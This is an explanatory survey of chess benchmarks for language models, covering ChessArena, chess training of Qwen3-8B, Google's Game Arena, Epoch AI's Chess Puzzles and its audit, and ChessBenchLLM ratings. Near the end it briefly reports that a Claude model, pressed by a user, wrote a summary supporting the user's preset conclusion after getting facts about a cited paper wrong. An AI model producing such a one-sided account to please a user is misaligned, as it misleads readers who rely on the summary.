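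Part of the drop in puzzle scores is expected because solving a puzzle takes several good moves in a row, so a specific failure of lookahead need not explain all of it. A model that finds a good move 39 percent of the time, as Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking did, would get two in a row about 15 percent of the time and three in a row about 6 percent. Its puzzle score of 11 percent lies between the two. o3 did much better at puzzles than this calculation predicts, which suggests that it could work out at least the simpler combinations.

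A high puzzle score wouldn't prove that a model looks ahead either. Maia networks normally choose a move without searching ahead, yet Maia-1100 beat every language model on this test. So the three tests can show where a model's play goes wrong, but not whether good play comes from reasoning or pattern matching.

One published example shows a more specific weakness. White is to move in this position:

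`rnbqkbnr/pp2pppp/3p4/8/3pP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4`

In one example, Black has just captured a pawn on d4, and White would normally recapture with the knight. When given a list of legal moves, Qwen3-235B answered `e4e5` without showing any reasoning. Without the list, it wrote a long analysis and chose `f1c4`, a bishop move. Liu and colleagues consider the second move better and present this as a case where the list held the model back.

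The analysis is poor, though. It lists the material as equal when White is a pawn down. It also rejects taking back with the knight, apparently on the assumption that Black's queen would recapture, but Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the queen from reaching d4. The analysis shows something like lookahead, with an error about the board only one ply ahead.

### What the modes add

Writing out their working helped some non-reasoning models more than others. In the move selection test with the list, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose a top move 16.1 percent of the time in Bullet and 26.7 percent in Blitz. GPT-4.1's rate rose only from 25.0 to 25.9 percent.

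Blindfold hurt the reasoning models most. Without the list of legal moves, 82.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's moves were legal in Standard but only 44.6 percent in Blindfold, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking's share fell from 90.7 to 43.6 percent. o3's share fell much less, from 98.0 to 86.9 percent. When Liu and colleagues asked models to write out the current position after a series of moves, DeepSeek-R1 got the whole position right in 5 of 100 cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking in one.

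GPT-4.1's share of legal moves hardly changed between Blitz (71.6 percent) and Blindfold (72.7 percent). Liu and colleagues found that non-reasoning models often guessed from the latest moves, so better memory of the board does not explain GPT-4.1's result. In one long game, GPT-4.1 moved the same bishop it had moved on its previous turn. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking tried to replay the same game from the beginning and got stuck repeating two knight moves.

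The record of earlier moves can help a model that also has the board. In Blitz without the list, adding the record in standard chess notation raised GPT-4.1's share of legal moves from 68.4 to 75.4 percent and its share of top moves from 28.4 to 34.5 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that this notation is more familiar to the model from training. *Game Arena* (2026) supplies both FEN and the record because some models could not read FEN reliably.

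### Training Qwen3-8B on chess

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which was near the bottom of their leaderboard, to play better. They did this in three stages:

1. The model learned from about 12,300 chess texts, including forum discussions, synthetic conversations and exercises in chess notation.
2. It learned from 21,278 worked examples in which larger non-reasoning models analysed a position and chose one of Stockfish's top three moves. A further 652 examples showed a model correcting an illegal move.
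3. It practised on 56,000 positions by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model wrote eight answers for each position, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

In the third stage, the model earned 0.1 for the right format, another 0.3 for a legal move and another 0.6 for a top move, so a legal but mediocre move still earned 0.4. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top moves, training collapsed, probably because the model found them too rarely to learn.

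| Stage | Squares identified (%) | Legal moves, no list (%) | Top moves, with list (%) | Rating, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 1335 |
| After chess texts | 63.5 | 15.1 | 13.6 | – |
| After worked examples | 70.5 | 66.3 | 23.4 | 1612 |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 87.6 | 40.2 | 1776 |

The finished model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, solved 10.5 percent of the puzzles when given the list, up from 1.4 percent. Its rating of 1776 is close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, but it is based on only 16 games (seven wins and nine draws), none of them against Maia.

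Without the list, Qwen3-8B-Chess's rating falls to 1472, below the random player's. The model forfeited nine of those 16 games and won the other seven only because its opponents forfeited. Liu and colleagues accept that it may still rely on memorisation. Its move selection score is also hard to compare with other models' scores, because Liu and colleagues chose the mix of easy and hard positions according to how often Qwen3-8B-Chess itself succeeded.

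Better moves did not always come with better reasoning. During the third stage, the model learned to take an undefended bishop that it had previously ignored. In another example, which Liu and colleagues offer as a sign of more rigorous analysis, it decided to capture a rook with its queen:

`2bq2k1/5p2/p4rn1/1pb1pNQ1/2p1P1P1/2P5/PPB2PN1/4R1K1 w - - 1 30`

In the model's analysis, Black recaptures on f6 with the knight from g6, and White goes on to win Black's queen. That recapture is illegal, because a knight cannot move one square sideways. In fact, Black's queen takes on f6, and White has lost a queen for a rook. The reward could not correct faulty analysis directly because it depended only on the format and the final move.

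*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) gives another reason for caution about such gains. A 25-million-parameter network trained only on positions and best moves beat larger chess-trained language models at puzzles, though Tang did not test Qwen3-8B-Chess.

### Whether the training helped outside chess

Liu and colleagues tested the model before and after chess training on six benchmarks outside chess.

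| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval | Predicting what code does | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| DROP | Questions about a text | 85.2 | 83.6 |

Only ZebraLogic shows a large gain. Its puzzles give clues about the residents of a row of houses, and the solver works out who lives where. The finished model's score on LiveCodeBench is unchanged, although Liu and colleagues report an improvement there too.

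Further experiments tested which part of the training helped with ZebraLogic. The first two stages raised the score only to 30.4. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it to 42.4 after those two stages, but only to 28.0 without them. The gain therefore came from combining the chess examples with later reinforcement learning, which did not have to involve chess.

The worked examples may have helped by teaching the model a general habit of working step by step. Qwen3-8B ran without its reasoning mode, and its answers grew longer during the chess reinforcement learning. In the published sample answers, the trained model also checks its work against the clues more often. To show that chess itself mattered, Liu and colleagues would have needed to compare the trained model with one trained on worked examples of similar length from another subject.

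## Game Arena: models against each other on Kaggle

Most of the games in ChessArena were between language models. Google has run a similar public contest, Game Arena, since August 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, launched the contest with Kaggle, a data-science competition website that Google owns. Chess was the only game at first.

At each turn, the harness sends the model the current position in FEN and a list of all earlier moves. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and to "play your strongest move". *Game Arena*, the September 2026 technical report, explains that a model might otherwise treat the task as a friendly or entertaining game. The model answers in standard chess notation, where `Bg2` means that a bishop moves to g2.

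The models cannot use tools such as chess engines, and they get no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the harness reports only that the move was illegal. The model then has three more attempts and loses the game if they all fail. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a time limit of 60 minutes per move. These conditions are stricter than those of LLM Chess, which offered the legal moves and repeated the position after an error, so tracking the board matters more in Game Arena.

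### The televised knockout

Game Arena opened with an exhibition from August 5 to 7, 2025. Chess.com's preview, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), lists eight entrants: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. They played knockout matches of up to four games.

All four quarter-finals ended 4–0. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 forfeited every game against o3 within eight moves. It played sound moves while it could follow known opening theory. After that, it misread the position in some games, and in others it located the pieces correctly but made errors about how they move. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Opus mostly by checkmate, but in one game it left pieces unprotected despite having two queens and a 32-point material lead.

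In the final, o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0. Luke McShane's column *LLM chess* (2025) in The Spectator goes through one of the games. After eleven moves each, o3 was to move as White in this position:

`r3k2r/1bqnbppp/p2ppn2/1p2P1B1/3N1PP1/2N2Q2/PPP4P/2KR1B1R w kq - 1 12`

White had just pushed a pawn from e4 to e5, which opened the long diagonal and exposed the queen on f3 to Black's bishop on b7. Instead of moving the queen, o3 protected it with `Bg2`. This only allowed White to recapture after Black took the queen, so White lost a queen for a bishop.

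Grok 4 gave the advantage back four moves later. It captured a pawn on d6 with its queen, and White's knight moved to f5, attacking the king and queen at once. Either player could have avoided its blunder by checking the opponent's next move. By move 22 each side had one rook left and White was a pawn ahead. Grok 4 resigned on move 54.

The opening was much better than what followed, probably because the models had learned it from books and websites. McShane notes that almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, in which White advances the king's pawn two squares and Black replies by advancing the c-pawn two squares. The first nine moves by each side in this game also appear in the same order in the sample prompt that *Game Arena* prints from a different game.

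### Why the leaderboard counts for more

A knockout produces a winner from very few games. Grok 4 reached the final by beating Gemini 2.5 Pro 3–2 in a match decided by a single tie-break game, according to Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had won the tie-break, it would have played o3 in the final. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 never met, so the exhibition could not show directly which of them was stronger.

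The leaderboard is based on separate games in which every model plays every other 40 times, 20 of them as White. By the error formula used for LLM Chess, the margin of error for two equal players is about ±340 Elo points after four games and ±108 after 40. Google had announced more than a hundred games per pair, which would have reduced the margin to about ±68. The technical report describes brackets as meant for public communication and bases its own analysis on the full set of games.

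### Carlsen's estimates and the leaderboard's

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, commented on the final and estimated Grok 4's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200, as The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI* reports. The leaderboard's human-equivalent ratings were much higher, at 1395 for Grok 4 and 1686 for o3, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025).

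*Game Arena* explains how the platform derives such figures. The platform first rates the models against each other with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the Elo formula but fits all the ratings at once. Suppose model A scores 76 percent against B, and B scores 76 percent against C. Each result implies a gap of 200 points, so A should score about 91 percent against C. If A scores lower than that, the program finds the three ratings that best fit all the results. The platform then sets the lowest model's rating to 0.

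To connect these numbers to an outside scale, models also play Stockfish at several reduced skill levels. Each level has an approximate rating on the scale of CCRL, a rating list for chess engines, and serves as an anchor, as the engine levels did in LLM Chess. According to the technical report, the estimates are less reliable for models outside the range of the engine levels.

Carlsen based his estimate on a handful of games, and it is unclear which rating scale he meant. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* describes a rating of 800 as slightly above a beginner's, but it is well above the chess.com average of 611 that Kolasani and colleagues give. The leaderboard's ratings are based on far more games, but a rating on an engine list only roughly predicts results against people, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a human amateur, and a model may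 find them easier or harder to exploit.

Carlsen compared Grok 4 to a club player who "has learnt theory and literally knows nothing else". Such a player looks strong for the first ten moves and then gives away a piece, and this unevenness makes any single number harder to interpret.

The two sets of estimates differ less on the gap between the models. o3 is 400 points ahead on Carlsen's figures and 291 ahead on the leaderboard's, which correspond to expected scores of 91 and 84 percent. The 4–0 result fits both, since, ignoring draws, o3 would win all four games of a match about 68 percent of the time on Carlsen's figures and about 50 percent on the leaderboard's.

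### Chess, poker and Werewolf in February 2026

On February 2, 2026, Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced a new chess leaderboard and two more games, poker and Werewolf, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in chess.

The table gives the results from the technical report. The third column of figures comes from a second version of the chess test, and the poker column shows average winnings per 100 hands.

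| Model | Chess rating | 95% range | Rating with set openings | Poker winnings | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | 1253 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | 1263 | +5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | 934 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | 889 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | 739 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | 635 | −19.2 | 6 |
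| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | 484 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | 252 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | 228 | +12.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | 102 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | – | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The two Gemini models are too close to rank against each other, but both are clearly ahead of o3. Gemini 3 Pro would be expected to score about 86 percent against o3.

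The second version of the test starts each game from one of 20 popular openings, because the models otherwise kept choosing the Sicilian. The ranking barely changed, so the Gemini models' lead did not depend on one favourite opening. But this is only a mild test of whether the models rely on memory, because the set openings are just one move by each side, and books and websites cover the usual continuations of them all.

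Stockfish's evaluations put the models about level on average during the opening, with the stronger ones pulling ahead in the middlegame. The weaker models also needed more retries after illegal moves. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 percent of them came in the first half. Leaving the king in check was a common error. The weaker models' ratings therefore partly reflect poor board tracking, as they did in ChessArena.

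Poker produced a very different ranking. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em without a betting limit. The table gives winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the harness dealt every sequence of hands twice and swapped the players' cards the second time. The number of hands and the repeated deals make these results much more reliable than GTBench's, which used 50 matches per opponent.

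In poker, GPT-5.2 won the most, and Gemini 3 Pro finished eighth of ten with a net loss. Gemini 3 Pro folded too often. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded its big blind 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini models led all the rankings, but Kelly had claimed this only for chess and Werewolf.

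In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to find the two werewolves among them, who try to avoid suspicion while eliminating the others. The result depends on a player's team-mates and role as well as on skill, so the researchers used about 31,500 games to estimate how well each model played each role. The Gemini models led again, but Grok 4, which was fifth in chess and third in poker, came second to last.

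### Later games and standings

Game Arena has kept adding games. Around March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead in Four in a Row by nearly 200 Elo points.

The technical report also proposes giving more games to closely matched pairs, because some of the fixed 40-game matches provide almost no information. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is expected to score 99.95 percent against DeepSeek V3.2. By the measure of information used for LLM Chess, their 40 games together provide less than a tenth as much information as one game between equally strong models.

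*Schedule, Rank, Profile* gives the newest chess standings, from November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led, and o3, which led in August 2025, had fallen to 17th of 39 models.

### "Pattern recognition and 'intuition'"

Kelly also contrasts the models with Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second. Kelly writes that language models "rely on pattern recognition and 'intuition'" to narrow down the possibilities, and compares this to human play. Kelly credits the Gemini models with strategic reasoning because their written thoughts refer to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

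Both descriptions could be true. A good human player often recognises two or three promising moves at once and then works out the replies to each. Shannon's type B program was meant to choose and examine lines similarly. But the models' play would be strategic reasoning only if they worked out the replies, and Kelly offers no evidence that they do.

The chess concepts are weak evidence because they describe only the current position. Shannon's scoring formula included mobility and weak pawns, but by itself it involved no lookahead. The models are also told to reason step by step about chess, so these terms would probably appear in their answers however they chose their moves.

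The sample prompt in *Game Arena* illustrates the problem. Black is to move in an endgame:

`8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54`

Black moved the rook from e5 to f5, which left White's king with only one legal move, to h3. Black can now give checkmate by moving the rook to h5. A player who chose the first rook move because it forced this mate had looked three plies ahead. But checkmate with a king and rook is one of the first things chess books teach, and a model could have produced the same moves because they resemble examples from its training text.

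The gap between strong and weak models widens after the opening, which is better evidence of skill than their chess vocabulary. Strong models keep playing well when games leave familiar theory, so they do more than reproduce memorised openings. They might be looking further ahead, or they might just recognise more kinds of middlegame position.

### A contest run by one of the competitors

Google owns both organisers and enters its own models, which often win. Kelly nevertheless calls the platform "independent", and Pinhata calls it "neutral". Google chooses the games, the prompt and the entrants, and its model developers could learn about new games before their competitors.

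The best reply is that outsiders can check much of the work. Google has published the harness and the complete game records, and it used other companies' models through their public interfaces. The results have also not always favoured Google. Chess.com's account of the final day, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished third in the exhibition by beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5. Gemini 3 Pro lost at poker. Newer Gemini models are also near the top of *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, so their lead in chess does not depend on Google's harness.

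The comparison may still be biased, even with open records. Each model ran on its developer's default settings, which may allow very different amounts of reasoning. In LLM Chess, o4-mini played much better on a higher effort setting. Developers may also have put different amounts of effort into chess. The Independent reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said the company had spent "almost no effort on chess". If Google put in more effort, Gemini's lead could partly reflect chess training rather than better general reasoning, though nothing in the results shows that it did.

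### A scale without a fixed point

The other objection is that games between language models show only which of them is stronger. The February rating of 1009 for o3 is its lead over DeepSeek V3.2, so it does not mean that o3 had become weaker since August, when its human-equivalent rating was 1686.

The games against Stockfish partly answer this objection by linking the ratings to opponents outside the pool. The link is only as accurate as the approximate ratings of the engine levels, and the chess rankings do not depend on it. Google acknowledged at the launch that specialised engines would beat every leading language model. Chessdom notes that the Top Chess Engine Championship requires an estimated rating of at least 3000. Taken at face value, o3's rating of 1686 implies that it would score about one point in 2,000 games against an engine that only just qualified.

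## Epoch AI's chess puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* tests a model on one decision at a time, whereas the result of a full chess game depends on dozens. The benchmark has 100 positions, each with a single best move, and a model's score is the percentage of those moves it finds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, published the benchmark on December 10, 2025, and released a repaired second version on October 14, 2026.

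### How a program makes the puzzles

The positions do not come from books or websites. A program generates them in four steps:

1. It begins a game with six random moves by each side.
2. Stockfish plays the rest of the game, with its strength limited to a randomly chosen Elo rating.
3. Stockfish at full strength then searches the finished game for positions that had a single best move which the weakened player missed.
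4. The program discards a position if the best move captures an undefended piece, or captures a more valuable piece with a less valuable one.

About one usable position came out of every five games, so the full set took roughly 500.

The random opening is the main protection against memorised answers. White has 20 legal first moves, and later positions usually offer more. Even with only 20 choices at each of the 12 random plies, there would be 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15, possible sequences. Training data from before the benchmark existed is therefore very unlikely to include any of its positions. The Lichess puzzles in ChessArena offer less protection because they come from a public collection.

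The third and fourth steps make the puzzles harder than ordinary positions. In each puzzle, a player has already made a mistake, and a solver cannot succeed just by capturing whatever can be taken without loss. Epoch AI describes the puzzles as ranging from somewhat straightforward to somewhat difficult.

### New positions, old patterns

An invented position shows what these steps keep and what they cannot rule out. White is to move:

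`3r2k1/5ppp/8/q7/8/8/4QPPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 30`

Each side has a queen, a rook and three pawns. The best move is `e2e8`, which gives check but lets Black's rook take White's queen. Black has no other way out of check. White's rook then recaptures on e8 and gives checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. Working out why the first move wins requires looking three plies ahead. The fourth step would not remove this position, since that move captures nothing and seems to lose a queen.

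But this is a back-rank mate, one of the most common themes in chess books, so a model that had never seen this position could still recognise the pattern. In *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) grade chess positions by how close they are to training text to separate recall from reasoning, which a single score on Epoch's 100 puzzles cannot do.

Guessing is a much smaller problem than on TTT-Bench's Tic-Tac-Toe questions. White has 32 legal moves in the example, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

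### What the model receives and how it answers

The prompt contains the position in FEN and instructions to work through the problem carefully and find the best next move. It includes no picture, earlier moves or list of legal moves. In version 2, the model may write up to a million tokens per puzzle, about 175 times as many as o4-mini wrote per move at high effort in LLM Chess. The harness updates the model on how many tokens remain.

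The model answers by calling a tool with a four-character move, such as `b1c3`. The call ends the conversation, so the model gets no second attempt. The harness marks the move correct only if it matches the answer key, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. An illegal move therefore scores the same as a legal but inferior one.

This grading is stricter than that in LLM Chess, where a move could differ from Stockfish's first choice without being counted as a mistake. It is reasonable here only because each position is supposed to have a single best move. Epoch AI used Stockfish to identify that move, but admits that its records are too poor to establish which version. Other researchers can check the answers with a current engine, but they cannot reproduce the original selection exactly.

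### Five human players

Epoch AI also gave 20 randomly chosen puzzles to each of five people, who worked alone without an engine. Four had US Chess Federation ratings and one had a chess.com rating. Player D accidentally saw the engine's solution to one puzzle, so that puzzle did not count.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Score (%) | 95% range (%) | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 | 75 | 53–89 | 2.0 |
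| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 | 75 | 53–89 | – |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.2 |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 | 47 | 27–68 | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (chess.com) | 8 of 20 | 40 | 22–61 | 6.8 |

The ranges are wide because 20 puzzles are very few. If a player's true success rate is p, the share solved in a sample of 20 has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/20). The range contains every p for which the observed 75 percent lies within 1.96 standard errors:

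|0.75 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The values that satisfy this range from about 0.53 to about 0.89, so on a much longer test Player A might solve from just over half of the puzzles to almost nine in ten.

All five ranges overlap, so the table cannot rank the players reliably. For example, it does not establish that player B is better at tactics than player C, whose rating is 230 points higher. The results show that the puzzles are hard for strong players who spend a few minutes on each. The test did not include beginners or measure how well the same players would do with an hour per puzzle.

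The sample was also harder than the full set. On average, AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on these puzzles than on all 100. The five players together solved 57 of 99, or 58 percent. If the sample was harder for people by the same amount, they would have solved about 63 percent of the full set.

### From under 40 to 64 percent

When Epoch AI published the benchmark, no leading model had reached 40 percent. *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, an article in the newsletter Signal to Noise, gave three scores around February 2026, and Doroshenko listed a new leader on July 11. The ranges in the table were calculated assuming one attempt at each puzzle.

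| Model | Reported | Score (%) | 95% range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 64 | 54–73 |
| GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | February 2026 | 49 | 39–59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | about 12 | 7–20 |
| Claude Opus (64,000 tokens of thinking) | February 2026 | 10 | 6–17 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among 55 entries. Its score is close to the adjusted figure for the five experienced players. It is below the raw scores of players A and B, but their ranges are so wide that the model could be better or worse than they are. Its 15-point lead over GPT-5.2 is only slightly larger than chance could explain with 100 puzzles.

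All these scores come from version 1, which Epoch AI no longer displays. Epoch AI re-ran every model it could on version 2 and found broadly similar scores, though the two versions are not exactly comparable. The 64 percent is therefore a reasonable guide to how the best models performed in mid-2026, but it may not be the current record because it predates newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The low Claude scores are the most puzzling. Signal to Noise attributes them to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model on selected kinds of tasks. On this view, OpenAI's models did better because their training included more that helped with chess, so the gap does not measure a difference in general reasoning. A later audit of the benchmark found another possible cause.

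### The audit of October 2026

Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, rated Chess Puzzles "Verified" but found several faults. The most serious was that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens without submitting a move, and the reported results did not distinguish these failures from wrong answers.

On a hard puzzle, a model might keep comparing candidate moves until it reached its output limit, which is 128,000 tokens for most current models. The version 1 harness then recorded no answer and gave the model no credit. Someone who saw only the percentage score would have assumed that the model could not find the move.

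Running out of tokens can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model submits a move in only 40 of 100 puzzles and gets 10 right. It scores 10 percent, although it solved 25 percent of the puzzles it answered. The 25 percent could overstate its ability if the model ran out of tokens mainly on the hardest puzzles. To measure its ability on the full set, a tester has to let it finish every puzzle.

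In version 2, the harness prompts a model to continue if it reaches its own output limit. If the model uses up the whole budget of a million tokens, the harness prompts it for an immediate answer at its lowest reasoning effort and records that it did. This last step still mixes two abilities, since a hurried answer after a million tokens may be little better than a guess. But it gives every model a chance to give a move, and researchers can count the forced answers separately.

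In version 1, a second language model extracted the chosen move from each reply, with a negligible number of errors. Epoch AI has since replaced this step with the answer tool and exact matching. Generality Labs also found that token budgets had varied within a single recorded version, so some models may have had more tokens for reasoning than others. Epoch has since published the benchmark's code and a log of changes. Content filters, which block replies that a developer's system considers unsafe, interrupted only 25 of the 14,800 answers in the first version 2 runs.

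Nobody has published a count of unfinished answers for the two Claude scores from February, so it is unknown how much running out of tokens affected them. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 was also rated almost 700 points below GPT-5.2 in Game Arena, which used a different harness. Weak chess and a faulty harness could both have lowered the puzzle scores, and their effects cannot be separated in the version 1 results.

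Such audits are useful because faults are common in AI benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced a wider series of benchmark reviews in *The Epoch Brief* on October 8. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that one newly reviewed benchmark had earned a "Verified" grade, three were flawed, and four provided too little information to judge.

### One move compared with a whole game

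A puzzle tests a single step, reading a position and choosing a move. The result doesn't depend on the model's earlier mistakes or an opponent's blunders. Failures to follow instructions also affect the score less than they would in a full game. A model that gives an unusable reply 2 percent of the time would lose about two answers on 100 puzzles. If games lasted 40 moves but ended at the first unusable reply, the same model would finish only 0.98^40, or about 45 percent, of them. Unusable replies commonly end games early in LLM Chess.

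The same isolation leaves out much of what a player has to do. The model does not have to form a plan and keep to it for twenty moves, or recover after losing a piece. It also does not have to turn an advantage into checkmate, which o4-mini often failed to do in LLM Chess. It submits only the first move, so it can be right without finding the continuation that makes the move good. Someone has also already identified the puzzle position as important. In a real game, a player has to notice such positions without help, and many positions have several moves that are about equally good.

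According to Kolasani and colleagues, whole games are also harder to prepare a model for than a fixed list of questions, because play varies from game to game. Epoch AI's positions were new when the program made them, but the public records of models' answers may end up in later training data. Replacing the puzzles would be easy, and Epoch AI says it can also generate harder ones as models improve.

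Even with new positions, developers could still train on the same type of task, because anyone can use Stockfish to generate millions of practice puzzles. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) therefore uses 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that it does not name. It records replies without a usable move as unanswered, but the method is otherwise much the same. Secrecy makes it harder to train specifically for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the prompt, the positions or the models' working, all of which they can inspect for the chess puzzles.

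Epoch has a separate test for the abilities that single positions leave out. It uses the video game Slay the Spire, in which a player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights, and early choices can help or hurt the player much later. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

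Epoch AI writes that "the broader significance of chess is low". It keeps the puzzles because they plausibly test spatial reasoning and planning, usually need only one request to the model per position, and left models room to improve when they were published. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the puzzles among the 59 benchmarks that feed into its general index of AI capabilities.

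## Why one model gets several chess ratings

Epoch AI's puzzles give each model a single percentage. Lists based on whole games give ratings, and one model can have several that are hundreds of points apart. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1511 on LLM Chess, 1149 on ChessBench, and either 2037 or 2178 on ChessBenchLLM, depending on its effort setting. In April, Doroshenko recorded a rating of 1874 on the *AI Chess Leaderboard (Reasoning)*, where the model ranked first among 264. Taken at face value, these ratings range from the level of a casual player to that of a strong club player.

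ChessBench and ChessBenchLLM are separate projects. A third project, also called ChessBench, is a dataset of 10 million games that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) released for training chess networks.

### ChessBenchLLM and its anchors

ChessBenchLLM publishes the list *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. At each turn, its harness sends the model the position in FEN, a text diagram of the board, all the earlier moves, the opponent's last move and any reasoning the model wrote on earlier turns. The model gets no list of legal moves and answers with one move in UCI notation. After an illegal move, the harness reports the error and allows one retry. A second illegal move loses the game, as under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation.

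The ratings use Glicko-2, with four anchors whose ratings are fixed. Three are programs that have played thousands of games on Lichess: the search engine Eubos (2357), Maia-1900 (1816) and Maia-1100 (1628). The fourth is the random player, at 400. Model ratings have no lower limit, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's is −500.

No anchor is rated between the random player, at 400, and Maia-1100, at 1628. A model rated 1014, halfway between them, has an expected score of about 97 percent against the random player and 3 percent against Maia-1100. A game against either provides about a ninth as much information about the model's rating as a game against an equal opponent, so ratings in this range depend heavily on games against other language models.

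The table shows part of the list in mid-November 2026.

| Player (effort) | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
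| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest) | 501 | 359–643 | 55 |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on ChessBenchLLM with seven wins, five losses and a draw. Its 206-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same effort setting could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 235 points. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is only just larger than the margin of error. Game Arena has much larger samples. ChessBenchLLM's are small partly because some models are expensive to run. A game costs about $4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on high effort, though only about 35 cents with Gemini 4 Carbon on medium.

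ChessBenchLLM converts 2243 to a FIDE rating of about 2132, using survey data from players who have both kinds of rating. That is the level of a strong club player, just below the 2200 that FIDE requires for its lowest title, Candidate Master. The same conversion puts the bottom of Gemini 4 Carbon's range at about 1825, the level of an ordinary club player, and the top above 2265. The maintainer expects language models to perform below these ratings against people, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

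### ChessBench at second hand

Benjamin Brumfield, a machine-learning engineer, runs ChessBench. Its July 2026 figures appear in a six-page summary, also titled *ChessBench* (2026), which a Claude model wrote. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), on a York University website, describes the argument that led to the summary. The user, jonathan, pressed the model to support the claim that language models fall short of a competent human at chess. The model first objected, and it got several facts about a cited paper wrong. The summary was therefore written to support a conclusion its user had already reached, and its account of ChessBench is unverified.

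ChessBench ranks models on three measures. Elo is the playing strength. Accuracy measures the quality of moves, though the summary does not give its formula. Coherence measures legal play:

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games without an illegal move

If 99.8 percent of a model's moves are legal and 91.7 percent of its games contain no illegal move, its coherence is 0.998 × 0.917, or about 0.915. Neither share can exceed 1, so a coherence of 0.915 means at most 8.5 percent of the games contained an illegal move.

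The table combines the summary's three top-five lists. A dash means that the model was not in the top five for that measure.

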